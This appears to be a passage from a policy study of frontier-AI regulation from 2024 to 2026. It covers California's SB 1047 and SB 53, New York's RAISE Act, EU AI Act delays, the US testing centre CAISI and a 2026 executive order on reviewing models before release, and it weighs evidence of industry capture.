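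The early bill also would have created a Frontier Model Division, which, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, would review developers' annual certifications of compliance. In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if lawmakers changed it to deter developers from causing harm instead of prescribing what they must do beforehand.

Wiener made many of these changes in August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. By his account, the amendments removed the new division and the penalty of perjury for false certifications. The state could now seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. Developers had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance", and anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model had no duties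 under the bill.

The bill also gained some protections. Developers would have to publish redacted safety plans and audit reports, rather than send them only to the new division. Guidance for auditors became binding rules, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings could face penalties. These gains were real, though Calvin had an interest in making the amendments look good. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly.

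The concessions persuaded only some of the industry. Anthropic (2024) wrote that the amended bill could meaningfully improve the prevention of serious risks, but still objected to some of the remaining powers to act before harm occurred. OpenAI opposed the bill, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks*. The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

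In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large system.

Newsom then appointed a group of experts, whose report in June 2025 recommended more transparency, and Wiener based SB 53 on their work. The new bill dropped SB 1047's duty of care, its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, and its oversight board. In July 2025 it still had independent audits from 2030. By September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) was listing changes that legislators had made "to address opposition concerns":

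- They removed the audits.
- They raised the revenue line for the fullest duties from $100 million to $500 million.
- They took away the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covered. The state's technology department would instead make a recommendation to the legislature each year.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They let developers send summaries of the risks from models they used internally to the state in confidence, instead of publishing the assessments.

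The two committee analyses also show some less prominent losses. The July draft required developers to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights. The September text required a report only if the access led to death or injury, so the theft of a dangerous model would not by itself have to be reported. The July draft would also have made developers disclose how much time and access they gave outside evaluators before release, and any limits on what those evaluators could tell the public or officials. The enacted law requires large developers to disclose only the "extent" of outside evaluators' involvement. Readers of those disclosures may therefore be unable to tell a week of black-box testing from a thorough examination.

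Opponents of SB 53 included the Chamber of Progress, which represents technology companies, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Transformer reported that companies lobbied against the bill mostly in private, in Wiener's office. OpenAI's head of global affairs also asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 has a much narrower provision, which lets federal rules replace only the incident reports, and only if those rules are at least as strict, and which does not count signing the EU code as compliance.

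In return, supporters of regulation got a law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and allows the state to fine them if they do not. It also protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers. After July, legislators also lowered the threshold for a "catastrophic risk" from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Anthropic became the first major developer to endorse the bill, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

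Newsom had objected to a threshold based on computation and cost, yet SB 53 kept the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and still left out smaller, specialised models. The annual review only partly answers his objection. The duties on covered companies changed more than the coverage did, which suggests that the strength of those duties mattered at least as much to the bill's fate.

SB 53 meets more of Carpenter and Moss's conditions for capture than most cases in AI policy, because a legislative committee recorded that opponents' concerns had led to the changes. But elected legislators made those changes openly, and a critic would still have to show that a stronger bill could have passed and would have served the public better.

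### How New York's law came to resemble California's

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It went further than SB 53 by forbidding large developers to release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The penalty was up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

Technology companies and investors lobbied against the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with provisions modelled on SB 53. The changes removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, adopted the $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The original bill would have covered a developer that could afford a $100 million training run but had little revenue, such as a start-up with no product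 on sale. The amended version exempts such a developer from the duties placed on large developers.

New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. New York's amendments also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, and California has no equivalent. If that office has enough skilled staff, it may matter more than the lost fines, because the state can only punish violations it detects.

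Companies had long complained about having to follow different rules in each state. The amendments reduced that problem, but they also removed one of the few chances to compare a strict law with a lenient one. Audits, which California had dropped, came up again in Illinois in 2026 with SB 315.

### Delay and new powers in the EU

The EU regulates general-purpose AI models according to their abilities, with computation as the starting point, and "high-risk" systems mainly according to their use, for example in schools or courts. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) show in *Regulating AI Agents* how much both sets of rules depend on industry. A European standards committee writes the technical standards for high-risk systems, and its members come largely from companies. Academics and civil society groups may join, but many lack the money to take part or do not know that they can.

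Independent experts drafted the code of practice for general-purpose models over nine months, with contributions from more than a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Under the AI Act, however, model developers have the leading role and other groups only support the process. The code lets developers choose the measures they consider "appropriate", provided they justify their choices. This flexibility is useful when the best tests change every few months, but it makes it harder for an official to show that a developer has done too little.

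Some critics alleged that leading American developers had privileged access near the end of the drafting and disproportionate influence on the final text. Gardhouse and colleagues repeat this, citing only an article that one of them co-wrote. The allegation may be true, but it needs independent evidence. By the time they wrote, 24 developers had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta had refused, though it still has to obey the law.

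The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. That June, the EU's member states gave final approval to a delay until 2 December 2027 for systems covered because of their use, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. A major reason was that the technical standards were late, and companies would have found it hard to comply without them. This was a sensible reason for a delay, but the committee responsible for the standards was made up largely of companies, and those companies gained time because it was slow. Calling this capture would require evidence that they slowed the work deliberately.

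At the same time, EU oversight of the most powerful models became stronger. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. According to Paskov and colleagues, it can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, require a developer to reduce a risk, and take a model off the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The legislation that delayed the high-risk duties also made the AI Office, rather than national authorities, responsible for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

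Unlike CAISI and UK AISI, the Commission can investigate a developer that refuses to cooperate, but it doesn't approve models before release. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments have the technical expertise and money to oversee AI agents effectively.

### When narrowing becomes erosion

There is a good case for covering only a few developers. When SB 53 was before the legislature, California's Justice Department expected to need eight staff to handle incident reports and enforce the law, according to the Senate Rules Committee (2025). Eight people could get to know five companies well, but with 200 companies, each employee would be responsible for 25, and the department would probably end up checking paperwork, as FAA overseers often did. Exempting small developers also reduces the risk of entry-barrier capture.

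The narrow approach can also be a first step. Brookings describes California's strategy as starting with transparency and building the evidence for later rules. In SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that it might then need to pass another law.

The case for narrow coverage at least partly supports raising the revenue threshold to $500 million. Developers below that threshold still have to publish a short report on each model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and report serious incidents. However, revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a start-up can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a very capable model before it sells anything.

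It does not support removing the audits or reducing the penalties. Only large developers would have faced the audits, so removing them did not help small companies. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer subject to the full duties. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, it is 0.01%. Legislators may have had other reasons, such as the shortage of qualified auditors, but the July draft had already allowed for that shortage by delaying the audits until 2030.

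SB 53 improved on the rules in force when Newsom signed it, since President Trump had revoked the federal reporting duty eight months earlier. Calling it an erosion of SB 1047 would be too simple, because SB 1047 never became law. Narrowing a law's coverage becomes erosion when it leaves out dangers that lawmakers meant to cover and nobody restores the coverage or addresses those dangers another way. The chain of comparisons in 510(k) clearance for medical devices had a similar weakness.

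A law can also weaken because legislators don't update it. If the best models come to need fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, SB 53's current wording will cover less of the danger. California's technology department must make its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can act on them. The July draft would have let the attorney general do so by regulation, though only for well-resourced developers at the frontier. In the EU, the Commission can change the computation threshold itself, subject to objections from the European Parliament and member states. This makes the threshold easier to keep up to date, but gives companies a reason to lobby the Commission whenever it considers a change.

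## The US testing centre under the Trump administration, 2025 and 2026

No law establishes CAISI, so the Trump administration could change its name twice, rewrite its mission, remove a director and stop its public reports without a vote in Congress. By contrast, legislators had to act in public to weaken or delay the AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

### The new mission of June 2025

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, although the institute never had the power to limit them. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the organisation's main role stayed more or less the same. It would still test models, make voluntary agreements with developers and act as the industry's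 main contact in government.

The centre's priorities did change. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that Lutnick wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A small centre has good reason to narrow its focus, but testing before release is also supposed to find dangers that nobody has demonstrated yet. Lutnick also told the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so it would now look for faults in American models while defending their makers abroad. This is a milder version of the conflict of interest at the Minerals Management Service, which inspected the rigs that brought in its revenue.

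Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, saw the change as part of a wider turn towards the technology industry. She contrasted the centre's role as industry's contact with the institute's earlier mission of working with academics and civil society as well as industry. But she wrote that civil society groups had struggled to be heard under President Biden too, so the change of government doesn't fully explain the turn towards industry.

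Earlier in 2025, Wired reported that managers had told staff to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" in AI systems, according to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. The instruction matched the administration's complaints about "woke AI", so it looks more like political control than a favour to developers.

### From new agreements to a halt in publication

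In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. That is a respectable number for a small centre, but it doesn't show how long the evaluations took or how much access the evaluators had.

The announcement soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered its removal (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reprinted in Hindustan Times). The department gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Neither article reports that the agreements ended.

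In early June, days after President Trump signed his order on reviewing new models, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. Cairncross wanted model testing to give more weight to security. CAISI kept testing, but a national security memo from the same week left it out of a section on AI threats. Some officials also complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

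Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June in a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI had still not resumed publication when the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) appeared on 8 November. By then the halt, which officials had tied to the start of a new programme, had lasted five months.

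Chris Fall resigned as the centre's director in July, and Arvind Raman, the head of its parent agency, NIST, became acting director. In late September Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. By 12 October the centre had its third name, CAISSI.

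The White House was also taking over the centre's management. About six months before October, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, to help run the centre, CNA reported, citing The Information. The three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources but are consistent with each other.

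The new arrangement was unstable from the start. After the November elections, the White House replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

### People from AI companies and investment firms

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, but he lasted four days. The department said it decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic (cited in MeriTalk, *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*).

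A director who had recently worked at Anthropic would have had a conflict of interest when the centre tested Anthropic's models. The usual remedy is to step aside from such decisions, but that is difficult in an industry with so few companies. If Burns had stepped aside from decisions about both of his former employers, he would have had no say over two of the five developers that had agreements with CAISI a month later.

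Even so, politics explains Burns's removal better. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted the company, according to Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). Some officials thought Burns lost his job over that feud. The administration also does not seem to have objected to AI companies in general. Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, kept his post even though he once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend).

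Christiano's case shows why a testing centre recruits from the companies it tests. Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and names him as an example. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted to attract them for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. But someone who plans to return to industry may test a future employer's models. The evidence on patent examiners and SEC lawyers suggests that this is a bigger worry than where a tester used to work.

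Fall, who replaced Burns, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, so choosing him avoided an obvious conflict of interest involving a developer. He left after about three months, and Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported no reason. His government background did not give the centre much influence. In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. Fall's office seems to have tested one of them a few days before Anthropic took it offline, but Transformer concludes that the results had little effect on what happened.

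David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two of the main designers of the administration's AI policy, were technology investors rather than experts in testing. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the firms behind the campaign for lighter AI rules. Investors profit when AI companies grow quickly. Even if they have sold all their shares, they may bring the industry's outlook into government, which would be cultural capture. Sacks warned that an overzealous testing process could slow the release of new models, whoever ran it.

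Krishnan's record only partly fits this account. He was part of a team that helped get Google, Microsoft and xAI to agree to early testing, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in PYMNTS's *Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishan Departs* (2026). An investor who wanted no scrutiny of AI companies would be unlikely to do that, although Krishnan may also have preferred voluntary tests to compulsory ones.

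Both men gave up their posts in 2026, but Sacks joined the president's council of science and technology advisers. Trump has since asked that council for a report on the risks of AI, so Sacks may help write the government's account of dangers he has tended to play down. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Ryan Baasch, an economic official, was continuing the two men's approach inside the White House.

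The Biden administration faced similar complaints. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that a senior technology adviser, Jason Matheny, and staff he brought in had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. The staff later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported, which some people called a conflict of interest. Matheny left the White House in June 2022, more than a year before the testing centre existed. A shared funder is a weaker tie than a former or future employer, because people may accept a grant from someone who already agrees with them.

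Keeping industry out of such posts altogether also risks filling them with people who lack the relevant expertise. Cairncross was a longtime Republican Party official, and senators questioned his lack of experience in cybersecurity before they confirmed him. A person familiar with his dismissal said Trump supported it because Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Such an official may owe nothing to AI companies and still be poorly placed to judge whether a test of their models is any good.

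### CAISI's budget and Britain's

The Associated Press puts CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer counts about $15 million and says that UK AISI has almost six times as much. The two ratios look inconsistent, but they imply similar British budgets:

- Eight times $10 million is $80 million.
- Six times $15 million is $90 million, and "almost six" suggests a little less.

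Transformer and the Associated Press give different figures for CAISI's budget, mainly because they treat a loan differently. Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, and a federal technology fund has lent it another $10 million, spread over two years. Transformer adds half of the loan to this year's total, while the Associated Press leaves it out. Transformer's figure better reflects what CAISI can spend now, while the lower figure better reflects its regular support, which Congress had not raised for two years. When the loan runs out, the centre will lose a third of its money unless other funding replaces it.

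Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the US centre. It has almost six times the money, so it has somewhat less than twice as much per employee, which it could spend on salaries, computing or outside experts.

The difference may show in the results. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models each list several weaknesses that UK AISI found, and none that CAISI found. This is only suggestive, because companies choose what to put in these reports and CAISI may have passed on its findings in confidence. CAISI did test some of Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic publicised the result.

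Few people defend the present budget. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in City Journal, a free-market think tank's magazine, argued that CAISI had the right focus but needed more capacity. Kratsios agreed in July that it could use more resources, and Congress is considering bills that would provide them. Support from both the White House and OpenAI makes it hard to argue that the industry as a whole has kept the centre short of money. A more ordinary explanation is that Congress set a small budget when the centre was new and has been slow to change it.

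### Three explanations for the centre's silence

The fear that the White House will suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry has some basis. The administration has relied heavily on companies to police themselves, and congressional Democrats have accused it of deferring to them too much. Ending public reports also spares companies the kind of embarrassment Anthropic faced in 2024, when the centre reported that publicly known tricks could defeat Claude's safeguards.

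OpenAI's behaviour doesn't fit this explanation well. In early June its policy blueprint called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and it discussed with officials how to preserve the centre's power. The halt also stopped reports on Chinese models, which a White House that wanted only to help American developers would have continued. Budd pointed out that CAISI had published serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which gave American businesses a reason to avoid them.

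OpenAI may still have been acting in its own interest. AI analysts told the Wall Street Journal that companies might worry that security officials would judge a model too risky and slow its release. CAISI was a familiar alternative that could not block a release. OpenAI had also asked California to accept a safety agreement with a federal agency in place of compliance with state law, and a stronger agency would make that request more persuasive. These possible motives don't make a bigger budget for the centre a bad idea.

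The evidence for political control is stronger. White House officials removed a director, apparently over his connection to a company in dispute with the administration. They also took down the announcement of the May agreements, stopped the reports and brought the centre's senior staff closer to the White House. The officials who stopped the reports wanted more attention to security, while the advisers closest to the industry wanted less testing. Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture would require evidence that companies sought the halt, and the published accounts contain none. Such evidence could still emerge, since most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed officials who have their own side to defend.

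However, CAISI may benefit from being closer to those in power. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where decisions are made. This is a fair point, given how little the centre's tests affected the decisions on Anthropic's models.

Britain's experience suggests that such closeness can work. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Transformer judges that UK AISI has more influence across government than CAISI does, although it has no regulatory powers either. But at least some of UK AISI's findings still reach the public, while CAISI's staff have no published record to point to if a politician misrepresents their work. They also have an informal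 reporting line and no permanent director. By November, closer ties to the White House had not visibly brought CAISI the extra money that supporters of the move hope for.

### What outsiders lose when the reports stop

Some findings should stay secret, especially those that could help an attacker. Budd accepted the need to protect national security and asked only for what officials could safely release.

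Without any reports, however, nobody outside government can tell a thorough test from a weak one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of new models have a dangerous flaw, and that a thorough test finds 80% of these flaws while a weak one finds 20%. A model that passes the thorough test still has about an 8% chance of being dangerous, compared with about 26% for one that passes the weak test. In both cases, the government would announce that it "found no serious problem".

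An evaluation's method matters as much as its score. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by the Associated Press, gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. An evaluator who checks only whether the booking is correct could miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. A published report would let other researchers see whether CAISI had checked every step. Publication also exposes errors, as it did with o1's conflicting scores.

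Companies can still quote the results they like. After CAISI tested Anthropic's safeguards in the summer of 2026, the company announced that the centre's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". That may well be true, but readers had no report from CAISI showing what it had tested, for how long, or whether it had reservations. If developers publicise only the good verdicts, the public won't hear about the bad ones, even if the evaluators are honest.

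Others cannot easily fill the gap. New York started its own testing programme with more than 80 scientists in November 2026, but the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported that six large technology companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Government test results could provide a check on those auditors, but only if people outside government can read them.

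Secrecy also makes it easier for standards to slip unnoticed. If CAISI cut a test from three weeks to one, or stopped asking for versions of a model without safeguards, outsiders would have no earlier report for comparison. CAISI could prevent this, without revealing anything useful to an attacker, by publishing how long it tested each model, what kind of access it had, which dangers it looked for and whether the developer fixed what it found.

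## The US order on reviewing models before release, 2026

The programme that led officials to halt CAISI's reports began as a response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 the model found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Someone with such a model could repair the flaws or use them to break into banks, hospitals and government networks. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners.

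Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* names OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as another reason for the administration's change of mind. President Trump had revoked Joe Biden's AI order, but his officials were now planning to examine models before release. Lennett reported that some of them publicly compared the idea to an "FDA for AI". An early unsigned draft would have made the review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware, but by May it was voluntary.

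### What section 3 provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop the classified cyber benchmark and choose the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, which could mean that the director sets the threshold, decides whether each model meets it, or both. The NSA breaks into foreign computer networks and protects sensitive American ones, so it has relevant expertise but also its own uses for an early look at a model that finds security flaws.

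The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under conditions that protect trade secrets. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, who get the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

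The 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, but many reports wrongly describe them as running up to its public release. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) made this mistake about the May draft, and Tech Times described the signed order as a review before public release. Suppose a developer gives a model to the government on 1 September, to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The 30 days would end on 1 October, a month before the public could use the model. The partners might find more faults during that month, but the order does not settle whether the government could keep testing.

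The administration gave up little with the clause ruling out a compulsory licence. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created a licence without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The clause also applies only to section 3 and does not limit the powers that agencies hold under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

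### How 90 days became 30

Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May with technology executives present, but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had persuaded the White House to drop it. They had allies on the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that all three spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning.

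Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and two of the three men dispute them. Musk wrote that he spoke to Trump only after Trump declined to sign, and that he still did not know what was in the order. Meta said that Zuckerberg, too, spoke to Trump only afterward. The evidence about Sacks is stronger. Pigman cites reports by Politico and others that Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March, called the president that morning and warned that the order would slow innovation. White House staff had thought he supported it, but the night before the call he began to voice concern that a later administration could make the voluntary review mandatory.

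Trump may not have needed much persuading. He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, and a source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation".

AI companies disagreed about the order. OpenAI supported it, according to Semafor, and Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also favoured voluntary vetting. Other companies wanted to cut the government's access from 90 days to 14. An industry source raised a safety objection to the longer period, telling Axios that it might stop developers from sharing a model with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests. That question was still open in October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

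Apart from the shorter review, the lobbying firm BGR found only one notable difference between the May draft and the order Trump signed 12 days later. The order required agencies to consult the national standards institute through the commerce secretary instead of directly. The May draft was already voluntary and ruled out licensing. Tech Times, citing Axios, credits Sacks and the White House official Ryan Baasch with winning both of those terms as well as the shorter review. If they did win those two terms, they did so before the May draft.

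Companies that wanted the period cut from 90 days to 14 got 30, about four-fifths of the reduction they had asked for. The remaining 16 days still matter, because 14 days contain only ten business days, half the EU code's minimum for most evaluations. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the change a minor win for the industry. He thought Sacks had lost the larger fight, because "practically the same document" became policy.

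This episode is some of the best evidence of industry influence on federal AI policy. Companies asked for a shorter review, an investor lobbied the president, and the president shortened the review. The evidence still doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture, because Trump already disliked regulation and two of the developers most likely to face the review supported it.

Sacks's interpretation of the order could matter more than the lost 60 days. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* quotes him calling the shorter period "a game changer", because developers could now comply without delaying a release. He also wrote that officials had agreed to apply the order only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not to "incremental version numbers of existing models". The order contains no such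 limit, and refers instead to a threshold, which a model could cross through many small improvements.

Suppose officials have reviewed a model that scores 40 on the benchmark, and they treat a rise of 15 points as a step-change. The developer then releases three updates that each add ten points. If officials compare each version with the last one they reviewed, the second update triggers a new review. If they compare each version only with the one before, the model reaches 70 without another review. The FAA's changed product rule had a similar weakness.

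### Anthropic's models go offline

On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a directive to Anthropic about Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the directive a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. According to a court filing by the nonprofit Protect Democracy (*Complaint*, 2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and access stopped worldwide.

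The bureau relied on export-control law, which Protect Democracy says no agency had previously used to control access to an AI model. The Harvard Law Review considered this a strained use of the law. Officials can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but the bureau has said that potential access alone does not count, and a model's future answers do not exist yet. The bureau could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items instead, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

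The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. Before that, access to Mythos 5 had been restored only for partners that government agencies had approved. The government has not published the partners' names or the criteria for choosing them.

OpenAI had a milder version of the same experience. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it gave the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The agencies had not yet finished the framework meant to govern such reviews.

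The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank more sympathetic to the industry, reached much the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited launch. "Licensing" overstates what is known, because the published accounts do not establish that OpenAI would have faced a penalty for refusing the government's request. But OpenAI had good reason to fear one, having seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks before it agreed.

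None of this looks like capture by industry, since the government kept one leading developer's products off the market for more than two weeks and delayed another's. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the administration was using the law against a company it was already fighting over the military use of its models. But the Center for American Progress, which strongly criticises the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another government might have done the same. The government has not published its reason, so outsiders cannot tell whether it acted for security or to punish the company.

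### The framework that only participants can read

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but declined to describe it. The official said that the framework was unclassified, but that this did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. The next day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies reviewed it with officials in Washington, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies that took part in the process would get the details.

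Some of the contents leaked. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), citing Axios' sources, reported that the review was aimed at closed models and exempted open-source ones. Semafor reported that, according to Politico's sources, it would also exempt cheaper products. Mitchell reported on 5 August that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models, so the open-source exemption may not last.

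The exemption for open models is hard to justify on security grounds. The Commerce Department could get Fable 5 taken offline within hours because it ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. If a developer released the weights of an equally capable model, people would keep their copies whatever the government ordered, so review before release would be more valuable for open models. The exemption would make sense if no open model came near the threshold, or if officials wanted to spare small developers the cost of review. Price is also a poor guide to danger, since developers can distill a cheap model from a stronger one.

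Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It asked for the framework's text, its legal basis, and the names of the participants and trusted partners, but not for the classified benchmark or threshold. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had set up under another part of the order. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the first response was 132 pages in which officials had redacted almost everything.

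On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all of the 30 records it had found in a further search, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). It did have to describe each record in an index, which gives outsiders a little information:

- The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- A draft of the executive order from 24 May contains discussion of the agencies' legal authority. The government cited no other record on the legal basis.
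- Another 28 records, mostly emails, told AI companies which partners could have a model before its release. They date from 25 June to 17 September.

The first of those emails came a day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6. The index does not name the companies, but the dates suggest officials were approving partners about five weeks before they finished the rules for doing so.

The government's reasons for withholding the framework are hard to reconcile with what the official told reporters in August, because one of them is an exemption that applies only to properly classified information. The government may have classified the document later, or the official may have meant only part of it. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these reasons by early November.

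### Whether the rules should be public

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), they argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies. Officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the August preview. A large developer that has read the rules can schedule its tests and negotiations around them, while a start-up may not know until late in development that its next model is covered.

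This could become entry-barrier capture, but the argument is weaker for now because companies that make only open or cheap models are reportedly exempt from the review and so lose little by not knowing its rules. The trusted-partner list is a more immediate problem. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, put the number of organisations with early access at about 100 and noted that the government has published no criteria for joining them. A security company on the list could start repairing its customers' software weeks before a competitor had seen the model. There is no public evidence that any company lobbied for the secrecy.

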